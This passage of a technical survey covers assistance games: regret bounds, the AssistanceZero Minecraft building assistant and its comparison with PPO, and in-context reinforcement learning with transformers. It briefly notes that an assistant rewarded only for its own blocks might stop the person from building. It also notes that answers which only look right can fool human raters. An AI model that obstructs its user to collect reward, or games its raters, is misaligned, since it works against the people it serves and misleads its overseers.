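In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan criticized the choice of setting. The project began with general tasks in which a person discovers their own reward. In such tasks, the robot needs a probability distribution over the person's beliefs, which are themselves a probability distribution, and this involved too many dimensions for standard solvers. Narrowing the project to bandits helped get it published but "cut away most of what made the original formalism interesting". Chan also says that hardly anyone in AI safety has built on the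 paper, mainly because assistance games proved too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings.

### Learning a code with the actual user

Instead of bringing a code from training, an assistant could work one out with the person it serves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this in the repeated game from the first section. The person's preference in round $t$ is $\theta_t$, and both players see the reward. The measure of success is assistance regret:

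$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H^t, \pi_A^t; \theta_t)$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the players earned. If the best pair would have earned 800 points and $\alpha$ is $1-1/e$, or about 0.63, the target is 506. Players who earned 480 have a regret of 26.

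An assistant's strategy is a table with one response for each human action. Once the table is fixed, the person only has to pick the entry that suits them best. Each added entry helps less the more entries the table already has. This property, called submodularity, makes it possible to find a good table efficiently.

The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the table can contain fractions of entries, then randomly rounds them to whole entries. The factor of $1-1/e$ comes from the rounding. Suppose any of three entries would satisfy a preference, and the fractional table contains a third of each, so the preference counts as fully satisfied in the easier problem. If each entry is then kept independently with probability one third, the final table contains at least one of them with probability $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70 percent. With $k$ entries the probability is $1-(1-1/k)^k$, which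 falls towards $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, as $k$ grows. The paper's rounding method does at least as well as independent draws.

The players must also coordinate without a shared controller. The person runs the algorithm for both players but carries out only the human's actions. For each human action, the assistant keeps a separate learner that finds by trial and error which response earns the highest reward. This works because the person's algorithm rarely changes its plan and the assistant's learners adapt quickly. Total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds.

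With a codebook agreed in advance, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds. Whenever the plan changes, the person plays a secret sequence of actions to signal the change, then communicates the assistant's new table. With five actions each and a million rounds, the signal takes 18 rounds and the table takes 5.

Neither method describes how an ordinary user behaves. The user would have to run an optimization algorithm, and the faster version also requires them to memorize a code. The assistant has to see the reward after every round. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins. If it could depend on the players' choices, the pair would lose at least a sixth of a point per round in some games with three preferences and two human actions, no matter how long they learned.

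The proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction uses the maximum coverage problem. In a simple example, a listener wants one of many songs but has only three buttons. The assistant answers each button with a playlist, and the pair earns 1 if the playlist contains the song. The best strategy is to assign the buttons to the three playlists that together contain the most songs. With three buttons, a computer could check every combination of playlists fairly quickly. But when the number of buttons can grow with the number of playlists, guaranteeing more than $1-1/e$ of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. If a learning algorithm had a better guarantee, training it on randomly drawn songs would produce strategies that could be used to determine whether one playlist per button could cover every song, which would make RP equal to NP. The difficulty also depends on having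 fewer buttons than songs. If every song had its own button, with no penalty for pressing it, the listener could name the song they wanted.

### Tasks with many steps

The negative result also holds for longer tasks, because a single exchange is a special case of them. Unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent of the best reward on all such tasks.

The positive result does not extend in the same way. Each round ends after the assistant's response, so the assistant can explore to learn what the person's actions mean but can never ask about the current preference. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a fixed preference as an open problem. Their argument would need to change because it relies on submodularity, which requires that two improvements add no more together than the sum of what they add separately. This condition fails when a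 question helps only through a later action. In the drinks problem, as the previous section showed, neither asking nor knowing how to use the answer helps by itself, but together they add 9 points.

Longer games are even harder when both players see only part of the world, as in the corridor experiment. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding the best pair of strategies is then NEXP-hard in general. There may also be several best pairs that use different signals, and some may require the person to adopt an unnatural code. If the person simply takes whatever option looks best at the moment, the assistant may do best by hiding information from them, because the choice they make without it reveals their preferences. The paper proves that the assistant no longer has this reason to hide information if the person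 can tell it what they want.

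## A Minecraft building assistant: learned beliefs with tree search

Most of the assistants described so far had to consider only a handful of possible human goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one for a task with many more, helping people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. The person sees the finished design as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's moves. The training algorithm, AssistanceZero, replaces the exact belief with a neural network's prediction of the design and uses that prediction in a tree search.

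### The building task

The world has 1,100 positions (11 × 10 × 10), each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, each player can do nothing, move one space, place a block or break one. There are over 20,000 actions counting every position and block type, but few are possible at any moment because players can reach only nearby blocks.

The designs are houses that people built freely in an earlier study, some of them shrunk to fit. The game allows more than $10^{400}$ designs, the number that ten choices at each of 400 positions would give. Nearly all would be random heaps of blocks. Real houses have floors, level walls and roofs, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few of the person's moves. Laidlaw and colleagues reserved some houses for testing.

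The reward depends on the edit distance $d(s,\theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current building $s$ into the design $\theta$. If $s'$ is the building after both players have acted, the shared reward is

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

Placing a correct block earns 1 point. Placing a block where the design has empty space loses 1 point, and breaking that block earns it back. Over a game, these rewards add up to the total reduction in distance from the design, however long the pair took. The assistant has a reason to hurry only because later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point earned 20 steps from now is worth 0.36, and one earned 60 steps from now is worth 0.05.

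### Four predictions from one history

The network reads the history $h$ of everything the assistant has seen and produces four outputs, or heads:

- the policy head gives a probability for each of the assistant's actions, $\pi(a^R \mid h)$;
- the value head estimates the reward still to come, $\hat V(h)$;
- the goal head gives a probability for each block type at each position, $\hat p(\theta \mid h)$, which takes 11,000 numbers;
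- the human-action head predicts what the person will do next, $\hat p(a^H \mid h)$.

Training alternates between playing and fitting. The assistant plays 256 games in parallel with a simulated person who can see the design, choosing its moves by tree search. The algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each step is

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \lambda_1 \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\hat V(h) - G\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h) \\ & + \lambda_4 \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h) \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a^H \mid h) \end{aligned}$$

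The $\lambda$s are weights, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The $\lambda_1$ term pulls the policy towards the choices made in the search, and the $\lambda_2$ term pulls the value estimate towards $G$, the discounted reward that followed. The two logarithms train the network to give high probability to the true design and to the person's actual move.

The goal head learns a belief because its loss uses the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true design. As in meta-learning, the belief comes from the mix of practice games. If a position holds stone in 70 percent of the games with a certain history, predicting stone with 70 percent probability gives the lowest average loss.

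The goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the $\lambda_4$ term keeps each prediction close to $\hat p_{\text{old}}$, the one the network made when it first played that step. In a small test without this term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25 to 18 percent, though both figures are uncertain by about 5 points.

### Why one prediction per block is enough

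Suppose the person is building a house entirely of stone or entirely of wood, with equal probability. An exact belief would contain only those two designs. The goal head instead gives stone a probability of one half at every position, which could also describe a random patchwork of the two materials.

The difference does not matter for this reward, because the edit distance is a sum over positions. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the parts are strongly related, so the expected reward for placing a stone block depends only on the probability that its position should hold stone.

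The relations do matter for learning. When the person places the first stone block, the probability of stone should rise everywhere else too. The network does this by predicting again from the longer history. It stores what it has learned about houses, such as that walls usually use one material, in its weights and not in the 11,000 probabilities.

This method could fail with a different reward. Suppose the pair scored only for a complete house, with ten blocks left to place. Using stone for all ten would succeed half the time, but multiplying the ten separate probabilities would give a chance of 1 in 1,024.

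### One simulation of the search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward for each move and the position that follows. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero uses its predictions instead. Each simulation starts from the current history and goes as follows:

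1. Choose the assistant's action with the highest value of
$$Q(h,a^R) + c\,\pi(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a^R)}$$
where $Q$ is the average result so far, $N$ counts earlier tries and $c$ controls exploration.
2. Draw the person's action from the human-action head.
3. Apply both actions to the world and add them to the history, giving $h'$.
4. Estimate the reward for the step by averaging over the goal head's prediction.
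5. Continue from $h'$ until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. Run the network on it, store its predictions, and use its value estimate for everything that would follow.
6. Update the averages along the path.

The third step lets the search account for the value of future learning. Each simulated human action is added to the history, which changes the network's goal prediction. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be four or five blocks high, and the person is about to either add to the fifth row or start the roof. If the assistant places a fifth-row block now, it earns +1 or −1, for an average of 0. If it waits one step, the person adds to the fifth row in half the simulations. The goal head then predicts the row with near certainty, so the same block is worth about 1. In the other simulations, the assistant leaves the row alone. Waiting is therefore worth about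 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for that block alone.

Hindsight optimization would value waiting as if it provided this information, even if the person were about to walk away. In this search, the information has to come from an action that the network expects the person to take. If that action fits both heights equally well, the goal prediction stays at one half and waiting gains nothing. A well-trained version of this search would therefore solve the drinks problem, because asking changes the belief there and waiting never does.

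POMCP, the tree search used in the cooking game, samples a goal and then generates the person's actions from it. AssistanceZero instead samples the person's action directly, without sampling a goal, and then predicts the goal again. This works only if the heads that predict actions and goals are consistent. For example, the updated probability of a stone wall, averaged over the actions the person might take, should equal the current probability. If the current probability were 50 percent and every predicted action raised it to 90, the search would overestimate how much the assistant learns by waiting, and the assistant would wait too often. Training both heads on the same games pushes them towards agreement, but no term in the loss enforces it.

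Laidlaw and colleagues also reduce the noise in the fourth step. They score the person's block using the goal prediction made after the person's action, and the assistant's block using the prediction made before it. The person's action is evidence about the design, so it belongs in the estimate of the person's reward. The assistant's action adds no evidence because the assistant chose it without seeing the design, just as the robot arm's pushing gave it no evidence about which bite the user wanted.

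The search tree is small. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) explains that tree search takes a great deal of computation when there are many actions, because it has to visit each node several times before the averages are informative. AssistanceZero runs 100 simulations per move in training, far too few to try 20,000 actions once each. It therefore chooses the type of action first and the position and block afterwards, and relies on the policy head to guide which actions it tries.

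Because of that reliance, the search could miss an informative action. If the policy head gives an action a probability of 0.001, then with $c = 1$ and 100 earlier simulations its exploration bonus is only 0.01. The search rescales results to run from 0 to 1, so it will probably never try an action with such a small bonus. The algorithm adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search, which gives such actions some chance of being tried.

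The value head partly makes up for the shallow tree. In the drinks problem, random play made a shallow search undervalue asking. A value head trained on real games can instead give a high value to histories in which the design is clear, once the assistant has learned to act on a clear design.

### Why training on reward alone failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without planning. PPO with a recurrent network is much the same approach as RL². The table shows average results over 1,000 games with houses the assistants had never seen. The simulated person in these games imitates recorded players. Each of the last three PPO rows adds a change to the row above.

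| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Recurrent PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| + reward only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| + extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in tests | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

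PPO had no trouble building a house when it could see the design, so the difficulty came from not knowing the goal. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly and loses points for them, so the easiest thing for it to learn early on is to stop placing blocks. Recurrent PPO learned to do almost nothing. Learning is harder still because even a sensible guess about the design sometimes loses a point, and because the shared reward also depends on the person's moves, which the assistant barely controls.

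An assistant benefits from placing blocks only if it can predict the design, but it gets no reward for predicting the design unless it places blocks. The same mutual dependency kept a policy from learning to ask in the drinks problem.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous. An assistant with that reward may earn more by keeping the person from building, so that it can place the blocks itself.

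AssistanceZero escapes the trap because its goal head is trained to predict the design, which the training program knows, so the head can improve even in games where the assistant stands still. This training signal is not enough by itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues gave PPO a similar goal-prediction head, its best version built 2.8 percent of the house, compared with 7.2 percent without the head. PPO had no search to turn the predictions into better moves.

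AssistanceZero used more computation than PPO in this comparison. According to the settings Laidlaw and colleagues list, AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million steps and PPO on about 4.9 million, and AssistanceZero also ran 100 simulations for each move. More games would probably not have helped PPO, because its policy had stopped placing blocks, but nobody tested it with the same amount of computation.

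Without memory, the AssistanceZero assistant's share of the building fell from about 25 percent to about zero, even though the network's input still showed which player had last changed each block.

### Planning stored in the policy

The assistant in the last row of the table used no search during the tests. It followed its policy head and did as well as the full version.

During training, the policy head learned to imitate the search, so by the end it could choose the same moves without running one. The finished assistant is therefore close to a meta-trained policy, except that its training targets came from search.

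A much larger search might still have found improvements. The tests allowed only 20 simulations per move, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time, whereas the policy had learned from searches that used 100.

Storing the plan in the weights also makes the assistant depend on how its practice partners behaved. If a real person behaves differently, the policy cannot work out a new response. Turning the search back on would be of limited help, because the search relies on the same learned predictions of what the person wants and will do.

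### Modelling the builder

Laidlaw and colleagues next had to choose a simulated person for training. They recorded 18 games by five people. In half of the games, an experienced player who could not see the design acted as the assistant, and the two players could communicate only through their moves. The researchers then compared three kinds of human model.

Reward-based models assume that people build nearly as well as they can. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one with PPO and another with AlphaZero. Imitation models learn, by behaviour cloning, to predict the recorded players' next moves. The third kind, piKL, runs a tree search that seeks reward but uses an imitation model to suggest moves, so it plans ahead while staying close to human habits.

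Three imitation models and three piKL models were trained on games played alone, games with a helper, or both. The table shows the best of each kind. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts real moves, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, playing alone | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
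| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, a score of 1.89 means the model gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15 percent on a typical step. PPO's score corresponds to about 1 in 200,000. The reward-based models build far too fast and choose moves that people don't. The imitation model predicts single moves best but builds too slowly, apparently because small errors lead it into situations the recordings never covered.

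A setting in piKL controls how strongly it follows the imitation model. A low setting produced a builder that was faster than people and whose moves matched theirs less closely, while a high setting produced one that was too slow, so the researchers chose a value in between. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) had earlier varied this setting to represent players of different skill, then trained a partner to play well with all of them.

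Imitating people well matters here only if it produces a good assistant, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight models, for 100 games per pair. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-based models produced the worst. For the remaining experiments, they used the piKL model trained on all the games.

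That model is limited because its search plans ahead as if the assistant will do nothing. The model therefore never chooses a move in order to teach the assistant or leave it work, unless the imitation part happens to suggest one. In terms of the block-building robot example, the assistant mostly learns to interpret the actions of a person who is acting alone.

### Tests against imitation and with real people

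Many AI assistants learn by predicting text and then imitating good answers. Laidlaw and colleagues built rough equivalents for the building game. One assistant learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict human moves without seeing the design, and it acted when it was confident of the next move, much like code completion. A second started from that network and learned to imitate the expert helper in the recordings through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

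The completion and SFT assistants didn't help much. The simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the completion assistant and 241 with the SFT assistant, which built about 3 percent of the house. With AssistanceZero, the person needed 179 actions, and the assistant built 26 percent. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the SFT assistant, but it had only nine recorded games with a helper to learn from. A larger set of expert recordings might have narrowed the gap.

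Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. Nobody told them which helper they had. On average, they rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the SFT assistant and 4.0 for the human expert, with 90 percent confidence intervals extending 0.3 to 0.5 points either way. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

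The result is encouraging because the assistant had trained only with a simulated person, and the houses and human partners were all new to it. It still has room to improve, since the expert was rated higher without seeing the design either.

### Learning from corrections

Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant responded when they corrected it. In one game, which Laidlaw and colleagues show on video, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps break the others. In other games, it waits for the person to outline the foundation and then digs it out with them, or, while the person works elsewhere, continues a roof they started.

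When the person breaks a block in the top row, the goal head raises the probability that the design has air there. Walls in the practice houses are usually level, so the goal head also lowers the probability that the other blocks in that row belong in the design. Breaking each of them then has a positive expected reward, even though nobody programmed a rule for corrections.

The assistant gets all of this information without seeking it, because it sees the whole building and every move the person makes, whatever it does itself. The person corrected the assistant because it had made a mistake, and there is no evidence that it deliberately built the wall too high to see how the person would react.

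The assistant cannot ask questions, because it can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. In principle, it could test a guess by placing a block where it is unsure and watching whether the person removes it. Suppose a fifth row of ten blocks has a 40 percent chance of being in the design. Placing one block there earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. If the person's reaction immediately revealed whether the row was wanted, the assistant could place the other nine blocks whenever it was, which is worth up to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points on average before discounting. An assistant that would otherwise learn about the row much later should accept the small initial loss.

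The signal is less clear than a spoken answer, because a person who leaves the block alone may want it there or may not have noticed it. Removing the block takes a step that the person could have used for building. The discount also limits the value of such a test, because an answer that becomes useful only 60 steps later counts for a twentieth of its full value.

No experiment shows whether AssistanceZero ever tests a person in this way. Laidlaw and colleagues did not count the blocks it placed at an expected loss or compare it with a search whose goal prediction stays fixed during each simulation. That comparison would isolate the value of planning to learn. The assistant's success could instead come entirely from good predictions and sensible action on its current belief. Javdani and colleagues' argument about the robot arm may also apply here. Someone who keeps building reveals the design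 anyway, so hindsight optimization with the same learned predictions might do nearly as well.

### From blocks to conversations

An open-source version of the assistant soon became available to ordinary players. Gensyn, a company that runs a network for training AI models, describes it in *Introducing BlockAssist*. The program plays Minecraft alongside someone and uses a recording of each finished game to train an updated model. Retraining on a particular player could correct a human model that fits them badly, but it could also make the assistant too sure that their next house will resemble their last. Gensyn gives no performance results.

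*MindZero* (2026) studies a related task on a grid, where a helper must work out which two coloured blocks a person wants to put together. Its model must generate possible goals from scratch at every step. Timing is difficult because the helper has little left to do if it infers the goal late, but it can hurt the person's progress if it acts early on a wrong guess.

A Minecraft design fits a fixed grid, so a network can make one prediction per position, but requests in conversation have no such format. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes candidate goals as the dialogue goes on, removes those that no longer fit and compares the rest in pairs to estimate which are most likely. The system then acts on the most likely set of goals. This method can handle goals that nobody listed in advance, but the less likely candidates don't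 directly influence the next action, so the system may lose the benefit of hedging.

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose training language models in assistance games. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. The hidden goal would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model, perhaps further trained on real chats, would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

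The proposal is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. An answer that only looks right can fool a rater, but it is less likely to fool a judge that knows the real task. Tests hidden from the user would give a coding assistant a reason to look for bugs the user has missed. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would also have a reason to ask clarifying questions when the first message left the task unclear.

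If the reward counts the user's time, asking such questions would lower the reward in exchange for information, a trade-off the building game lacks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' outline, the reward depends only on whether the assistant completes the task, so a designer would need to add a penalty for each turn or discount later rewards. The search would also need to change, because there are far more than 20,000 possible messages. One prediction per part would not be enough either, because the quality of an essay or a program is not a sum over separate parts.

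Some pieces of this plan now exist. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which the assistant can ask questions, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains assistants through whole conversations with simulated users. The model of the human remains a weak point. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may learn to handle only the narrow range of conversations that model produces, and fail with real people.

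## Transformers that infer the task from context: tests on bandit problems

The language models that Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train can already adapt to a new task from their input alone, with their weights fixed. Researchers call this in-context inference and often study it in bandit problems, the rows of slot machines from earlier sections. Each machine is called an arm, and an agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. The agent's regret is the total payout it gives up by not always pulling the best arm. If the best arm pays 0.8 on average and the agent spends ten pulls on an arm that averages 0.5, its regret is 3.

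Researchers usually compare a new method with two older algorithms, Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB). Thompson sampling is posterior sampling applied to bandits. UCB scores each arm by its average payout so far plus a margin that is larger for arms it has tried less often, then pulls the arm with the highest score.

### Learning to predict the best arm

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. They call it the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). For bandits, each training example takes four steps:

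1. Create a task with five arms, whose average payouts are random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Generate a context of up to 500 pulls and their noisy payouts. A random rule picks the arms, so the context need not show good play.
3. Label the context with the arm that has the highest true average, which the training program knows and the transformer does not.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to reduce $-\sum_j \log M(a^* \mid D_j)$, where $a^*$ is the label, $D_j$ is the first $j$ pulls, and $M$ is the probability the transformer gives to the label.

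In a new task, the context starts empty. The transformer assigns each arm a probability, and the agent samples an arm from those probabilities. It then adds the arm and its payout to the context and repeats. If the agent has only a fixed record of someone else's pulls, it takes the arm with the highest probability instead.

This procedure has no explicit rule for exploring, but ideal training turns it into posterior sampling. As with AssistanceZero's goal head, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the practice tasks. For an ideally trained transformer,

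$$M(a \mid D) = \sum_{\theta:\, a^*(\theta) = a} b(\theta \mid D)$$

where $b(\theta \mid D)$ is the belief about the task after context $D$ and $a^*(\theta)$ is the best arm in task $\theta$. Drawing an arm from these probabilities is the same as drawing a task from the belief and pulling its best arm.

Lee and colleagues prove this equivalence under two main assumptions. The transformer must fit the practice distribution exactly, and whoever chose the arms in the practice contexts must have known no more than the contexts show. An expert's pulls would break the second assumption, because an expert's choice of an arm is itself evidence that the arm is good. For tasks with many steps, the proof also needs a small change to training, so that the agent follows one sampled task throughout an episode instead of switching at every step.

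In tests on 200 new bandits, DPT's regret over 500 pulls matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. DPT can also learn structure that isn't built into it. In one experiment, the arms' payouts all depended on a few shared hidden numbers, so each pull carried information about other arms. The practice contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that didn't use this information. DPT did much better than that algorithm and nearly as well as one with the relationship between the arms built in.

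### Imitating a whole learning history

A year earlier, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had proposed imitating a learner instead of an expert. The method trains a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saves everything it does from the start of training to the end. A transformer then learns to predict each action from the history before it, and to do this well it has to model how the learner improves. The labels include the learner's exploratory actions, whereas DPT's labels contain only the best action for each task.

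Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on expert behaviour alone, and it failed to explore or learn in most of their environments. Its training contexts contained only good play. DPT uses expert labels too, but it pairs them with contexts that contain poor play, so it learns what to do after a bad start.

Laskin and colleagues distilled UCB on a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls, where the odd-numbered arms usually had the good rewards during training. When they moved the good rewards to even-numbered arms, the distilled algorithm still did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² did not adapt as well. The method also learned to search a dark room of 289 squares for a hidden goal that gave a reward only once per episode.

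Collecting the histories takes a lot of computation. Laskin and colleagues used 2,000 of them for the dark rooms and 4,000 for a 3D maze. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) adds that the ability to learn from context is unstable and can fade as training continues.

### Why the labels contain no questions

An assistant trained like DPT would learn from an expert who knows what the user wants. In the drinks problem, that expert serves each user the drink they want and never asks, because asking loses a point and would tell the expert nothing new. "Ask" therefore never appears as a training label, and an ideally trained model assigns it a probability of 0. At the start, the model assigns tea and coffee 0.5 each, so it serves one at random and earns 0 on average, whereas asking first would earn 9.

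DPT may learn to use answers without learning to ask questions. If some practice contexts contain a question followed by "tea", the label after them is always to serve tea, and the model learns this easily. But more training makes it less likely to ask. A policy trained by reward could get stuck for a different reason, because it stopped asking before it had learned to use the answers.

This weakness does not show up in ordinary bandits, because every arm is the best one in some task and so appears among the labels. Pulling an arm also reveals something about its payout, so the model explores as a by-product of guessing which arm is best. The weakness does show up in a slightly different bandit, the eleven-machine problem from the section on meta-learning. Pulling the eleventh machine reveals which of the others is best, but it is never the best itself, so it is never a label. An ideally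 trained DPT would therefore try the other machines one by one and earn little more than half as much as an agent that pulled the eleventh machine first.

Imitating a learner helps only if the learner asks questions for good reasons. Suppose the source algorithm practises for many episodes with one user, who always wants tea. It soon learns that serving tea earns 10, and after that, asking questions doesn't help it. Its history contains a few early questions, asked while it was trying actions at random, but it asks fewer as it learns. A model trained on such histories might occasionally ask by accident, but it would not learn to ask each new user before serving.

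### When actions are continuous

With a continuous choice, such as a price or a temperature, even the accidental exploration can disappear. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* that the loss function determines how the ideal model behaves. Under the log loss that Lee and colleagues used, the model does posterior sampling. Under squared error, a common choice for predicting numbers, it takes the average of the best actions across the possible tasks, with no randomness.

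A pricing example shows what can go wrong. Suppose all of a shop's customers are of the same type, which is equally likely to be A or B. At price $p$, each customer buys with probability $1 - p/4$ if they are type A, so the best price is 2, and with probability $0.4 - p/20$ if they are type B, so the best price is 4. If the shop charges the average of the two best prices, which is 3, customers of either type buy 25 percent of the time. The shop therefore learns nothing from whether a customer buys, its belief stays at even odds, and it charges 3 forever. It loses an average of 0.25 per customer if they are type A and 0.05 if they are type B. Charging 2 even a few times would help the shop tell the types apart, because 50 percent of type A customers would buy at that price, compared with 30 percent of type B.

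Wang and colleagues prove that such cases exist in both pricing problems and bandits with continuous actions, and that regret then grows in proportion to time whichever task is the true one. However, they never saw this in their experiments, where the transformer usually beat the standard algorithms over 100 steps. They suggest that a real transformer makes small errors, which act as exploration. A shop that charges 2.9 by mistake will eventually learn which customers it has. Small errors help less in the drinks problem, because no action lies between serving tea and asking.

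### Labels that would restore asking

To learn to ask, a model needs labels from an expert who knows only what the context shows. The right label for a context $D$ is the Bayes-optimal action,

$$a^\dagger(D) = \arg\max_a Q(b_D, a)$$

where $b_D$ is the belief after $D$ and $Q$ comes from the Bellman equation over beliefs. At the start of the drinks problem this label is "ask", and after an answer it is the drink the user named. A model that imitated these labels perfectly would earn 9. But producing them means solving the planning problem that the approximation was supposed to avoid, at least for the practice tasks. AssistanceZero does something close to this when its policy learns to imitate the results of a tree search.

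Training a network to predict the expert's values instead of the expert's choices does not work. If the network is trained with squared error to predict how much each action is worth to someone who knows the goal, its ideal prediction is the average of those values over the possible goals. This is the hindsight score from the robot arm section. An assistant using it in the drinks problem would wait twice and then guess.

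Other work changes the training objective. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) says that standard DPT lacks exploration and adds a curiosity term, which favours actions whose average reward a separate predictor gets wrong. This could help in a bandit, but it would not teach an assistant to ask. Asking always earns −1 in the drinks problem, so the predictor would soon get its reward right and the term would vanish. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) trains one network to infer the answer from the evidence and rewards a second network for actions that help the first. That would favour asking about the drink, but the aim is to identify the answer, not to decide whether it is worth the points lost by asking.

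Better inference alone would not fix the problem either. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers with two objectives and measured how well their internal states tracked the evidence. The errors were similar, at 0.021 and 0.024 on the same scale, but the two objectives led to opposite decisions when the Bayes-optimal action differed from that of a more short-sighted rule.

A designer can keep these two parts separate by having the transformer infer the task and a planner choose the actions. *Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration* (Jiang, Ke and van Hasselt, 2023) does this in a game about transforming stones with potions. The transformer predicts which transformations are possible, and the agent then samples one set of possibilities from these predictions and plans as if it were true. This approached the performance of exact posterior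 sampling but, like posterior sampling, doesn't account for the value of the information an action would provide. A designer could give the transformer's predictions to a planner that does, without retraining the transformer.

### Does the trained model really sample from a posterior?

The proof that DPT performs posterior sampling assumes ideal training. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models do sample from the posterior. They derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet and looked for violations.

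The first is sufficient-statistic invariance. In a simple bandit with a known amount of noise, the belief about an arm depends only on how many times the agent has pulled it and its total payout. Payouts of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 lead to the same belief in any order, and so do three payouts of 0.5. Chen and colleagues changed contexts by sorting the pulls from the lowest payout to the highest, or by replacing each arm's payouts with random ones that had the same total. Neither change affects the belief, so neither should have changed the model's probabilities.

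The second condition is the martingale property. A posterior sampler that gives an arm a 40 percent chance now should expect to give it 40 percent later, on average over everything it predicts will happen:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \;\big|\; D_n\big] = \pi(a \mid D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is the current context and $D_{n+m}$ is that context after $m$ more pulls, with actions and payouts that the model generates itself. If the average drifted upwards, the model would be generating evidence that its current predictions should already reflect.

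DPT predicts only actions and cannot generate the payouts needed for this test, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its payout, while GDPT learns to continue records of Thompson sampling by predicting the next arm and payout. They tested the models on bandits whose payouts have bell-curve noise, bandits whose arms either pay out or don't, and linear bandits, where the arms' payouts depend on shared hidden numbers.

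| Model | Same belief, different context | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | violated in every test | not testable |
| DPT′ | violated in every test | violated in every test |
| GDPT | violated in every test | violated in 78 of 80 tests |

The two exceptions had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, not far above the 0.05 threshold. Many of the others were below $10^{-300}$. Chen and colleagues also built versions of DPT and DPT′ that cannot react to the order of the pulls. These passed the sorting test automatically but failed every other test.

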